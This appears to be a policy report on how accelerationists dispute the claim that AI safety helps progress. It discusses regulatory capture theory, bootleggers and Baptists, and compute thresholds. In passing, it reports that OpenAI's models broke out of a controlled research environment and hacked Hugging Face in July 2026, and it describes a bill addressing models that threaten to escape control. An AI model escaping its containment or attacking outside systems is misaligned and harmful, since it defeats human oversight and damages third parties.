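# How accelerationists answer the claim that AI safety helps progress

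## The claim that safety helps progress, and five replies to it

AI safety is the work of preventing artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse, or systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend. It includes technical research, model testing by companies and government institutes, and laws that bind developers. People who favour this work often also argue that safety measures help AI progress, adoption or growth instead of hindering them. This report calls that argument the enabler claim. Governments have reason to like it, because ministers who accept it can promise both growth and caution.

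Accelerationists reject the claim that AI safety helps progress. The term covers anyone who thinks that companies should build AI fast and that most safety rules do more harm than good, including people who agree on little else. They give five replies. Some accuse AI firms of backing safety rules to make the regulator serve their own interests, and some argue that such rules keep small firms out of the market regardless of intent. Others say that moderate talk of safety hides a demand to slow down, that governments that accept some precaution keep adding more, or that the market already gives customers the safety they want.

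Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic, the AI company most often at the centre of the dispute, sells its models partly on a reputation for safety. Marc Andreessen, the best-known author on the accelerationist side, runs a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups.

### Four versions of the claim

Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, argued in November 2024 that safety helps progress by building trust. She was speaking at the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that test advanced models. "Safety breeds trust. Trust speeds adoption. Adoption leads to more innovation," she said, as TIME reported. The reasoning is that most buyers cannot inspect a model, so a credible outside test gives them one less reason to hold off, and wider use then pays for the next round of development. Her prepared text, *Remarks by Commerce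 Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening*, adds that safety work also lowers the risk of burdensome regulation later.

The first step in Raimondo's argument is the weakest. Gavin Baker, an investor, argued in August 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had fuelled the public's dislike of AI by talking so much about its dangers, and that this dislike was feeding opposition to new data centres. If Baker is right, talk of safety damages trust. Amodei answered that warnings were not the main cause, that the industry faced a crisis of trust, and that companies would end it by delivering benefits such as cures for cancer. Kahn (2026) reported the exchange for Fortune in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. Amodei's answer also fits Raimondo's argument badly, since he expects results, rather than testing, to win people over.

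In February 2026 Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, warned that firms were rushing products out before anyone understood their flaws, and that this had raised the risk of a Hindenburg-style disaster (Sample, 2026, *AI race 'raises risk of tech Hindenburg disaster'*, the Guardian). The Hindenburg was a German passenger airship that caught fire while landing in New Jersey in 1937, which destroyed public confidence in airships. On this account, safety measures help progress by making it less likely that one accident will discredit the whole technology. This argument holds only if a disaster is reasonably likely without the measures, and if the public would then turn against AI in general and not only the company at fault. Airships are a convenient precedent for the second condition because travellers could switch to aeroplanes, but it is less clear what a business that had rebuilt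 its work around AI would switch to.

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sees safety as part of what customers buy. Steven Levy interviewed her on stage in WIRED's *Teaching AI to Think Responsibly* (December 2025). Briefly's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* quotes her as saying, "No one says 'we want a less safe product.'" A bank has no use for a model that invents figures or leaks account details, so preventing those faults is ordinary engineering.

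Some commercial evidence supports her view. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, reported that Anthropic's emphasis on safety was helping it win over big business. By August 2026, Bloomberg's unnamed sources put the company's annual revenue run rate at $65 billion, more than seven times its pace at the end of 2025. But the same reporting attributed part of the growth to demand for its coding tools, and revenue figures don't show how many customers chose the model for its safety rather than its coding ability. "Safety" also has a narrower meaning here, covering only the faults a customer would notice.

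The last version of the claim compares safety to a car's brakes. Tsipursky's *Why AI Needs Brakes Before It Can Go Faster* (September 2026) argued that companies giving AI agents access to code, customer data and workplace systems need a reliable way to stop them. For a real car, ignoring reaction time, the stopping distance is *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is the speed and *a* is the braking deceleration. A driver who can see a distance *d* ahead can therefore travel safely at up to √(2*ad*), and doubling the deceleration raises that limit by about 41 per cent.

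Better brakes raise the safe speed, but they raise the actual speed only if the driver was holding back for lack of them. The metaphor therefore works where fear of losing control keeps companies from using AI agents. If competition already has developers driving as fast as they can, better brakes make the journey safer but no quicker. TechSpective's *Prudent Guardrails for the AI Race* (2025), an interview with the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act on AI safety, contains a more cautious version of the metaphor, in which speed without brakes ends in a wall. That version gives a reason to have brakes without implying that they increase speed.

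### Restaurants, cars and the word "despite"

Kahn's August 2026 column makes the general case that safety helps progress. He was answering David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's former AI "czar", who had said that an AI regulator would be "a DMV for AI". The DMV is the state office that licenses American drivers and is notorious for long queues. Sacks predicted that models would wait in line for approval while China, free of such constraints, moved ahead.

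Kahn begins with a quip by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell that a San Francisco sandwich shop must comply with more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic. Yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants. Kahn grants that food rules somewhat limit their number and that big chains probably comply more easily than family businesses, but he thinks the public is better off with the rules. He makes the same case for cars, arguing that most people support licensing drivers and inspecting vehicles, and that regulation is not the main reason the car industry is concentrated. He also points out that China already has stricter rules than the United States on data labelling and on identifying AI-generated content.

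These are fair points against Sacks's prediction, but they do not establish the enabler claim. Kahn shows that an industry can prosper under safety rules, as San Francisco's 3,000 restaurants do under health inspection, but not that the rules help it prosper. The column's headline describes industries that thrive "despite" safety regulation, and Kahn concedes that rules can reduce the number of competitors and favour large companies. The restaurant comparison also doesn't address Sacks's complaint about delay, because an inspector visits a kitchen from time to time but does not approve each new dish before the chef may serve it.

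The word "safety" covers both what companies choose to do and what the law makes them do. Raimondo insisted that the US institute was not a regulator, and its testing arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary. Daniela Amodei was describing a commercial choice, while Kahn was defending rules. Someone can accept that careful testing sells products and still think a law requiring it would do damage, and many accelerationists hold roughly that position.

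### Who the accelerationists are

Andreessen, who co-founded Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on 16 October 2023. In it he argues that growth is the source of nearly everything good, that technology is the only perpetual source of growth, and that free markets are the best way to produce technology. He describes AI as a universal problem solver that could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and pandemics. He concludes that any slowing of AI causes deaths, and he calls the deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented a form of murder.

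404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* applies Andreessen's sentence about deceleration to regulation. The two claims are equivalent only if regulation slows AI down, which believers in the enabler claim deny. Andreessen assumes in the manifesto that regulation slows AI down, without arguing for it.

Near the end of his manifesto, Andreessen lists enemies, which he describes as bad ideas, not bad people. He says a "demoralization campaign" has gone on for six decades "under varying names", including existential risk, sustainability, trust and safety, tech ethics and risk management. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* pointed out that his own firm has a written code of ethics, and that Meta, on whose board he sat, employs a large trust-and-safety workforce. It also offered a charitable reading, that the quotation marks around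 each item signal decent ideas that institutions have taken too far. Gary Marcus, a scientist who has founded two AI companies, objected to the list as a fellow optimist. His *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?* argued that working on the risks is how people get to the promised benefits, which is the simplest form of the enabler claim.

Andreessen's closing reading list begins with two accounts from effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", an online movement that began in 2022 when a few pseudonymous writers started arguing for unrestricted technological progress. One of them, "Beff Jezos", turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. These writers want civilisation to expand through the universe and use ever more energy. Most of them consider the risk of human extinction from AI negligible, and argue that if it were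 real, many AIs competing in a market would contain it better than a government could.

Sacks has held government office. His case rests on rivalry with China and on a fear that a few firms will control the technology. He says frontier AI is too powerful to centralise.

Policy writers in think tanks, such as Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, work more closely with the text of bills. Their main concern in 2026 is preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws on the same matter. R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* warned of an "AI Articles of Confederation", in which state legislators approach the technology from so many angles that they create a protectionist patchwork. Preemption requires an act of Congress, so this position is very different from e/acc's suspicion of all government. The dispute over preemption is partly about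 speed. Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the RAISE Act, defends state action because states move faster, and told TechSpective that New York had passed about 774 bills in 2023.

People in both parties dislike slowing down. In *Congress Shouldn't Stop AI Innovation*, House Democrat Liccardo (2026) argued that slower innovation would let China write the rules for the next century. He also wants policies on job losses from automation, so the accelerationist label only partly fits him.

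### The five replies, by what they allege

The best-known reply accuses some safety advocates of seeking regulatory capture, in which a regulator or rule comes to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, described himself as "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Andreessen had raised the same suspicion in a June 2023 essay about "bootleggers", people who profit quietly from a rule that others support on principle. The investor Reid Hoffman sided with Anthropic against Sacks (Nolan 2025, *Reid Hoffman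 rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

Sacks usually adds that only Anthropic could easily comply with the rules it wants, so start-ups and open-source models would disappear. Whether safety rules create a moat, an advantage that keeps competitors out of a market, depends largely on whom they cover. Most target frontier models, the most capable of their time, which legislators usually identify by a compute threshold, the number of calculations used to train the model. Common thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOPs). One FLOP is a single calculation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10^26, and ten thousand such chips would need about four months. Few companies can pay for that much computing. Dario Amodei bases his answer to Sacks on this, saying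 that Anthropic favours rules that exempt firms with low revenue or low training budgets, or that apply only to cutting-edge models.

Another reply is that the claim lacks candour. Accelerationists suspect a motte-and-bailey, in which a speaker makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and returns to the bold one once the challenger has gone. Here the modest claim would be "safety helps growth" and the bold one "slow down". Andreessen's phrase about varying names expresses the suspicion in its broadest form. Raimondo's speech shows why the suspicion is somewhat plausible. She said that her message was not about slowing innovation, but also that a system nobody can certify as safe should stay off the market and that developers should work at a pace that lets society adjust. A government that took the last two statements literally would slow some releases. But she made all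 three statements in the same speech, which suggests that she was not concealing a demand.

The precautionary ratchet argument is that precaution expands and seldom shrinks back, so the harm from the first rule matters less than the harm from the rules that follow. The Precautionary Principle is, roughly, the rule that a new technology should wait until someone has shown it to be safe. Andreessen writes that it "would have prevented virtually all progress since man first harnessed fire", and blames it for stunting nuclear power. The R Street Institute similarly feared that state AI laws might "spiral out of control".

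Finally, accelerationists call safety rules redundant. Andreessen argues that the market disciplines sellers, since those whose customers stay away either learn and change or go out of business. Daniela Amodei's argument unexpectedly supports this reply, because if customers reward safe products, a critic may fairly ask why the law should require them. The usual answer is that some harms are externalities, meaning they fall on people outside the transaction that causes them. A company that buys an AI agent has a strong reason to care whether it deletes the company's files, but much less reason to care whether it attacks a stranger's files. Wooldridge's disaster would also be an externality, since the public would be angry at careful firms as well as the careless one.

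| Reply | What it alleges | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would undercut it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory capture | A motive: firms back safety rules for gain | Firms press for rules that burden rivals and resist those that bind themselves | Firms back rules that cost them most; people with nothing to gain raised the same concerns earlier |
| Moat | An effect: rules shut out small firms | Start-ups bear heavy compliance costs, or leave the market after a rule takes effect | Thresholds exempt small developers, and new firms keep entering |
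| Motte-and-bailey | A lack of candour: modest arguments hide a demand to slow down | The same people defend mild measures in public and seek a halt elsewhere | Advocates say openly how much slowing they want, or oppose it |
| Precautionary ratchet | A trajectory: precaution grows and does not shrink | Legislators widen the scope of rules and rarely repeal them | Legislators narrow, delay or repeal rules |
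| Markets suffice | A redundancy: customers already secure the safety they want | Developers adopt the measures unprompted, and keep them under competition | Harm to outsiders goes uncorrected, or firms drop measures to keep pace |

### Motives and effects

Whether the enabler claim is true depends on what safety measures do to adoption, investment and research, so a reply about motive cannot settle it. Even if Sacks is entirely right about Anthropic's motives, the public might still recoil from AI after a disaster, as Wooldridge expects, and a shutdown mechanism might still persuade a nervous hospital to buy an AI system. Likewise, Andreessen's investments do not make it false that compliance costs weigh more on small firms.

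Motive does affect how far to trust a witness. That matters most for the argument from product quality, where much of the evidence is what Anthropic's executives say about their own customers. Motive also gives outsiders a reason to read the fine print of a bill that a company supports. But a bill's effect can differ from the motive behind it. A company may fail to get the protection from competitors that it seeks, and a sincere legislator may create such protection by accident.

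The charge of poor candour is also about the speakers. The other three replies are about effects, but none of them directly contradicts the claim that safety helps progress. A rule could drive out small developers and still speed up adoption by making hospitals and banks comfortable with the large ones, in which case the dispute is over whether progress means more firms or more use. The first safety rule could help even if the tenth does harm. Those who argue from markets accept that safety sells, but deny any need for the law.

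Events in the summer of 2026 gave both sides new material. In July OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to call for a pause on AI. Londoño (2026) objected that this was the wrong solution in *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. Dario Amodei had been making his own case for safeguards since January, in essays that began with "The Adolescence of Technology". Frazier (2026) assessed that essay's recommendations for Lawfare in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*. California already had a law on frontier AI, but there was no federal equivalent when Kahn wrote in August. By early September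 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep a working means of shutting them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action when a model threatens to escape control.

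## How regulatory capture works, and how the theory is applied to AI safety

When accelerationists accuse AI companies of seeking regulatory capture, they are using an economic theory more than fifty years old. The theory explains why a business might welcome rules that cost it money, and why legislators might pass them. Economists built it by studying oil refiners, railways and airlines, and later scholars found that it explains less than its first readers thought.

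### Why industries want regulation

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit rather than the public's. The state can compel people, which no company can do, and an industry gains a great deal if the state uses that power in its favour.

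Stigler thought that an industry might want four things from the state: subsidies, control over who may enter the market, rules that hold back rival products or promote complementary ones, and enforced prices. A subsidy is less attractive than it sounds because new firms would soon enter the industry to claim a share of it. His example was the American quota system for imported oil, which raised the cost of petroleum products by $5 billion or more a year. He reckoned that $2.5 billion in cash would have suited the refiners just as well, except that they would have had to share it with every newcomer.

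He therefore expected any industry with enough political power to try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which chose the airlines that could fly the main American routes, had not let in a single new trunk airline since it was created in 1938. Accelerationists fear that an AI regulator would do the same.

Democracies adopt such rules even though consumers lose more from them than the industry gains and have far more votes. Stigler's explanation starts with the effort it takes to follow policy. Spread over roughly 200 million Americans, a $5 billion loss comes to about $25 each. Few people would spend an evening learning how import quotas work to save $25, and anyone who did would still have only one vote, cast every few years on a candidate's whole record. If a hundred firms shared the $2.5 billion gain, each would receive $25 million a year, easily enough to pay for full-time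 lobbyists.

Parties need votes and money, and industries can help with both. A legislator who refuses favours to ten large industries therefore makes ten well-funded enemies, while the voters spared ten small losses barely notice. Stigler also guessed that an industry with few firms can spend more on lobbying, because each firm finds it harder to let the others pay.

Stigler's best evidence came from the limits that every state set on the size and weight of trucks, which were taking freight from the railways in the early 1930s. Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. It is hard to think of a road-safety reason for that difference. Across the states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where rail journeys were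 too long for trucks to be much of a threat to the railways, and where the roads were better. He also studied when states began to license occupations such as barbers and vets, but admitted those results were not robust.

Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article and that his evidence was thin. Even the truck findings have another possible explanation, since states with long rail journeys may have fewer people, and heavy trucks do less harm on empty roads. Events also went against the strongest version of the theory. Within about ten years of the article, the United States had deregulated airlines and trucking and adopted environmental and consumer rules that industry opposed. Sam Peltzman, who put the theory into mathematical form in 1976, reached a milder conclusion.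 In his version, a regulator wants support from both consumers and the industry, so it gives neither side everything it asks for.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler explained why industries want rules but had less to say about how they win public support for them. Bruce Yandle explained that after working in government. In 1976 he joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body, to review proposed regulations. He expected to teach the regulators some economics, but many already knew plenty. He was more surprised that some companies were afraid he might succeed in getting rid of costly rules.

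Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) uses the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for the laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they remove legal competitors on Sundays. Regulators are content because a rule that shuts every bar is easy to administer. Yandle thought that officials try to avoid trouble for themselves, such as making mistakes or annoying legislators, and that a simple rule for everyone helps with that.

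Sixteen years later, Yandle described the division of labour more fully in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. Baptists make the moral case for a regulation in public, while bootleggers quietly share some of their expected profits with politicians. He thought that neither moral appeals nor campaign money could alone get the regulation passed. The Baptists also monitor enforcement, so the bootleggers don't have to.

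The two groups don't want quite the same thing. Baptists might support a ban on drinking on Sundays, but bootleggers would not, since they want less competition and just as many drinkers. Bootleggers therefore care more about a law's details than its purpose. Yandle's favourite case is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required all new coal-fired power plants, even those burning clean coal, to install expensive scrubbers to remove sulphur from their smoke. Most environmental groups celebrated. So did groups tied to the high-sulphur coal of the eastern states, since a plant that must install a scrubber anyway has less reason to buy cleaner coal from the west.

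He suggested several signs that such a coalition may be at work. One is a rule that prescribes a technology instead of setting a target and letting firms find the cheapest way to meet it. Another is a rule that treats new plants more strictly than old ones, or exempts existing firms altogether through a "grandfather clause". These signs are useful for AI because anyone can look for them in the text of a bill without guessing what its supporters privately want.

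Yandle's other well-known case is weaker. In the early 1990s, court decisions and regulations to protect the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had restricted logging on 320,000 acres of its own land, but lumber prices rose sharply and its first-quarter earnings rose 81 per cent, to $86.6 million. Weyerhaeuser clearly gained from the rules, but the profit alone doesn't show that it had any part in making them.

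### Andreessen's version

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, urged a Senate subcommittee to regulate AI. The following month Marc Andreessen published his reply to the general alarm about AI. He told an interviewer that he had written it because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington" (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'*).

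In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) takes his example from Prohibition, the nationwide ban on alcohol in the 1920s, where Yandle had used Sunday closing. His Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens human existence. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved AI companies, protected from start-ups and open-source models. The comparison is a little loose, because bootleggers sell illegally while the legal shops are shut, whereas Andreessen's executives would run the companies still allowed to operate, which makes Stigler's airlines a closer match.

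Andreessen then widens the second category, writing that a cynic would add anyone whom a university, think tank, activist group or media outlet pays to attack AI. The humanities scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, followed one of the links Andreessen gave as support. It led to a project by researchers already employed at Stanford, who had found many benefits in AI as well as some causes for concern.

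Calling salaried AI safety researchers bootleggers also drops the economic part of Yandle's theory, in which bootleggers profit from the rule itself because it removes their competitors. A researcher may have a reason to exaggerate the danger, since alarm attracts grants, but a licensing law would not give her a monopoly. If being paid were enough to make someone a bootlegger, venture capitalists who argue against AI rules would be bootleggers too.

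Andreessen's main claim is that the bootleggers usually win. His evidence is the Dodd-Frank Act, which the US passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Its sincere supporters wanted to deal with banks that were "too big to fail". He says that the big banks co-opted the law and are now much larger than they were in 2008. That growth would be consistent with co-option, but also with other explanations. Several of the largest banks grew by taking over failing rivals during the crisis, before Congress passed the Act. To show co-option, he would need to say which provisions the banks obtained and how those provisions held back smaller competitors, but he doesn't explain either.

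Andreessen concedes the most important point, that the bootleggers can exploit the Baptists even when the Baptists are right, and that "it isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives". He promises to consider the arguments on their merits, and makes two about extinction. The first is that AI is code that people own and control, so it cannot want anything. This has held up badly, since OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, whether or not software can want things. The second is that the people who fear AI have not said what evidence would prove them wrong, and it is fair to ask them to. He then returns to motives, and suggests that the people who warn about AI are boasting, earning a living from alarm, or caught up in a cult.

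### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

David Sacks was working on AI policy in the White House when he made his charge against Anthropic in October 2025. He cast the company as both the Baptist and the bootlegger in Andreessen's account, because it warns about AI and would profit from the warning. In the late 1990s, Yandle had called similar groups bootleggers in Baptist costumes. His example was American corn growers, who were in danger of losing a subsidy for ethanol fuel. They began to campaign on global warming, and they kept the subsidy.

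Sacks reads the fear in Jack Clark's essay as a way to get rules that suit Anthropic, but if Clark meant what he wrote, the fear is why his company wants rules. The essay would look the same either way, so reading it more closely can't settle the question.

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) try to set out what evidence would establish regulatory capture. They complain that people blame capture for almost any failure of regulation and rarely check whether it happened. They compare such claims to a murder inquiry in which neighbours heard the victim arguing with his son a few days before the death. The argument is a reason to investigate the son, but no court would convict him on that alone.

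To prove regulatory capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, an accuser must say what policy would serve the public interest, show that actual policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition "exceptionally demanding" and notes that Carpenter and Moss themselves doubt that any case meets it without controversy. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board of the early 1970s comes closest.

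Even if a company admitted to supporting regulation for its own benefit, that would be only part of the proof of capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president against seeking repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act. He wrote that the commission supervising the railways could be of great use to them because it satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing. Historians have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows what one interested lawyer predicted, and that whether the commission did what he expected still has to be checked.

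Sacks's charge has a problem at the first step of this test. He thinks the public interest lies in having many competing AI companies and staying ahead of China. Safety advocates would add protection from accidents and misuse, which some of them consider the most important part. The two sides would therefore disagree about whether the same testing requirement moved policy away from the public interest. By using the word "capture", Sacks assumes an answer to the disputed question of how dangerous AI is.

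His case is stronger on action, since Anthropic openly lobbies for AI rules. The best available evidence of its intent is the content of the rules it supports. Dario Amodei favours exemptions for small firms, which would be an odd request from a company trying to shut out start-ups. It would be less odd from a company worried about rivals of its own size, or about well-funded newcomers slightly smaller than itself. The level of the compute threshold therefore matters, as well as its existence.

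Stigler's theory also fits those exemptions better than Sacks's account does. Stigler argued that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, because politicians count votes as well as sales. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 per cent of their daily consumption, and the largest only 3.8 per cent. He also expected an industry to have trouble winning favourable rules when the people who would pay for them were organised. Anyone who wants a protective AI law faces start-ups, investors and open-source developers with money and lobbyists of their own.

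### Strong capture, weak capture and mixed coalitions

Even if Sacks could prove everything he alleges about Anthropic's motives and influence, it would not follow that the rules were worse than having none. Moss and Carpenter distinguish strong capture from weak capture in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion of the same book. A regulation with benefits *B* and costs *K* is worth having if *B* − *K* is at least *η*, the smallest net benefit that would make it preferable to the alternative. If industry influence does damage *C* to the regulation, capture is strong when *B* − *K* − *C* is less than *η*, and weak otherwise.

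For example, a testing rule for AI models might prevent harm worth 100, cost 60, and need only to break even, so that *η* is zero. If a company lobbies for a loophole that lets through harm worth 15, the rule still does 25 worth of good. This is weak capture, and the sensible remedy is to close the loophole. If the company instead obtains paperwork requirements that cost its smaller rivals 50, the rule does net harm of 10. This is strong capture, and repealing the rule would be better than leaving it alone. Moss and Carpenter suspect that most regulators suffer only from weak capture, and they think outright repeal makes sense only when capture is strong.

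People who argue about AI disagree most about *B*. Someone who thinks unregulated AI could cause a catastrophe will put *B* so high that hardly any amount of lobbying could outweigh it. Andreessen, who thinks the extinction risk is a superstition, would say the rules aren't worth having even without lobbying. Evidence of capture should change the minds of people in between, who think a rule is barely worth having, but they are probably a smaller audience than Sacks hoped for.

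We learn even less from who supports a rule. Yandle's theory is about why some rules pass and survive, and a good rule needs political support as much as a bad one does. Yandle himself wrote that once you know about bootleggers and Baptists, "They are everywhere." Suppose 95 per cent of bad rules have a commercial backer, and so do 90 per cent of good ones. Someone who thinks a rule equally likely to be good or bad, and then learns that a company supports it, should raise the probability that it is bad from 50 to about 51 per cent. These figures are invented, but the result will be similar whenever commercial support is nearly as common for good rules as for bad ones.

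A historical case in Moss and Carpenter's book illustrates the same point without invented figures. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasting, which suited the stations already on air. Later writers took this as a classic case of capture. Moss and a co-author went back to the record and found no sign that broadcasters had exerted improper influence. Every major interest group had supported the decision, including listeners and radio manufacturers, because it kept costs down and reception good. Carrigan and Coglianese similarly criticize Stigler for assuming a conflict between private and public interests without establishing it.

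Commercial support is still a good reason to read a bill carefully. A law that required every developer to use a testing method patented by one company, or that exempted models already on sale, would show the signs Yandle described. There would be fewer of those signs in a law that required developers to publish their safety plans but let them choose the methods.

### Whether AI is unusually easy to capture

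Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, thinks technology laws are especially vulnerable to capture. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), he starts from Stigler's argument about concentrated gains and adds that legislators cannot predict how a fast-moving technology will develop, and that regulators often turn to the industry for the expertise they lack. He concludes that the companies a technology law targets, the "Googles and Facebooks of the world", are likely to shape it. He prefers to rely on laws that apply to everyone, such as those on fraud, negligence and breach of contract.

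Yandle's later article gives some support to this remedy. He argued that industries often prefer detailed federal rules to the common law, the law that judges develop case by case, because judges are unpredictable and sometimes shut polluters down. Companies cannot easily use court judgments to form a cartel. But courts mostly act after someone has been hurt, and in the accidents that safety advocates fear most, damages would come too late or be too large for any company to pay.

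AI has several features that make capture easier. Few companies can train a frontier model, and those companies employ many of the experts. James Kwak, a contributor to Carpenter and Moss's book, describes "cultural capture", in which regulators come to see the world as the industry does, without being bribed, and sincerely believe that they are serving the public. This could happen to a government that hires its testers from AI companies, and the testers could be too alarmed or too relaxed, depending on which companies they came from.

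Another contributor, Nolan McCarty, cautions that when a subject is complicated, regulators must get their information from the firms they regulate, so their decisions will often seem to favour industry even if they are doing their best for the public. Such regulation may still be better than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. The caution applies well to AI, where it would be a mistake to conclude that companies control an agency because it consults them. Moss and Carpenter think capture can be remedied, and they list existing defences such as public comment on draft rules, court review and independent experts.

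Rapid technical change may also make capture less attractive. Yandle noticed that firms ask for rules that suit their current technology and then are stuck with those rules when the technology changes. AT&T's telephone monopoly weakened in this way when microwave and satellite links overtook its wires. An AI company that got its present methods written into law could be in the same position within a year or two.

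### Companies that profit from having no rules

Accelerationists usually apply the theory to people who want regulation, but it applies equally well to people who oppose it. Moss and Carpenter call it "corrosive capture" when firms use their influence to avoid or weaken rules. They think this is probably much more common today than firms seeking regulation for their own benefit, because most modern regulation concerns health, safety and the environment and costs firms money without protecting them from competitors. Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar who wrote a chapter of their book, thinks the word "capture" is no longer useful because companies now mostly try to weaken regulation.

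The logic is the same as in Stigler's oil example. A developer that skips a month of safety testing keeps all the money and time it saves, while the extra risk falls on millions of people. Most of them will never hear about it, and none has much reason to lobby against it. An investor with stakes in many AI start-ups gains in the same way as the developer. If concentrated interests usually defeat scattered ones, we should expect AI companies and their backers to block some rules that would benefit the public.

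They would also need Baptists, the people who make the moral case. *Bootleggers & Baptists (2018)*, a working paper by a regulatory economist who had served in several administrations, applies Yandle's theory to deregulation and finds that the moral arguments that succeed vary greatly between administrations. Accelerationists have a strong moral argument. Andreessen calls developing AI a moral obligation to our children, and many who agree with him have no financial stake in AI. He does have one, so by his own definitions he is both a Baptist and a bootlegger, which is also what Sacks says about Anthropic.

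None of this proves accelerationists wrong about AI rules, for the same reasons that Anthropic's revenue doesn't prove Anthropic wrong. Anyone who alleges corrosive capture also has to say what the public interest requires and show that industry pressure moved policy away from it. But companies that want no rule have an easier task than companies that want a favourable one. Carpenter and Moss point out that American institutions make any policy change difficult, because a bill must pass both houses of Congress and survive the filibuster and a possible presidential veto. A company seeking protection through federal law needs its bill to get through every stage with the useful details intact, while its opponents need to stop it at only one.

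## Whether legal thresholds shield large developers from smaller rivals

A law can protect large companies even if it doesn't name them and none of them lobbied for it. If every company pays the same amount to comply, the cost takes up a larger share of a small company's income. Sacks says AI safety rules would put start-ups at this disadvantage. Legislators know about the problem, and most of their frontier AI laws and bills exempt small developers or require less of them. Whether the exemptions work depends on where the thresholds are and whether anyone updates them as computing gets cheaper.

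### How a fixed cost favours large firms

A compliance cost that is the same for every company takes a larger share of a small company's revenue than of a large one's. If a safety plan, a round of testing and an audit together cost $5 million a year, they would take 25 per cent of revenue at a company with yearly revenue of $20 million and 0.01 per cent at one with $50 billion, a 2,500-fold difference.

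A $5 million compliance cost can even raise the large company's profit. Suppose both companies make 20 cents of profit on each dollar of sales before paying it. The small company, with $20 million in sales, goes from a $4 million profit to a $1 million loss and closes. If two companies of that size close and their customers move to the large one, it gains $40 million in sales and $8 million in profit, which is $3 million more than it spent on compliance. Economists call this raising rivals' costs.

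An exemption reverses the effect. If the law applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million, the $20 million company pays nothing and stays in business, so the large company spends its $5 million and gains no customers. No covered company pays more than 1 per cent of its revenue, which is *F* divided by the threshold. The small company gains only a tiny advantage over its largest rival, which is worse off by one part in ten thousand. Exempting small firms can stop a fixed cost from shielding large ones, but it does little to help small firms catch up.

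The exemption also creates a problem for companies near the threshold, though a minor one for their size. A company that grows from $490 million to $510 million earns an extra $4 million in profit but takes on a $5 million cost, so it is better off not growing unless it can get past $515 million.

The cost of delay, unlike that of paperwork, grows with a company's revenue. Suppose a new model would raise a company's revenue by 10 per cent. Waiting six weeks to release it would cost about 1.2 per cent of a year's revenue. For the $50 billion company that is nearly $600 million, more than a hundred times the cost of the paperwork. A start-up would lose the same share, but it would also have to pay its staff while it waited, often with investors' money. The queue for approval that Sacks predicts would therefore hurt small firms most if it covered everybody. If it covered only the frontier, it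 would cost the largest firms a lot of money and give the firms behind them time to catch up.

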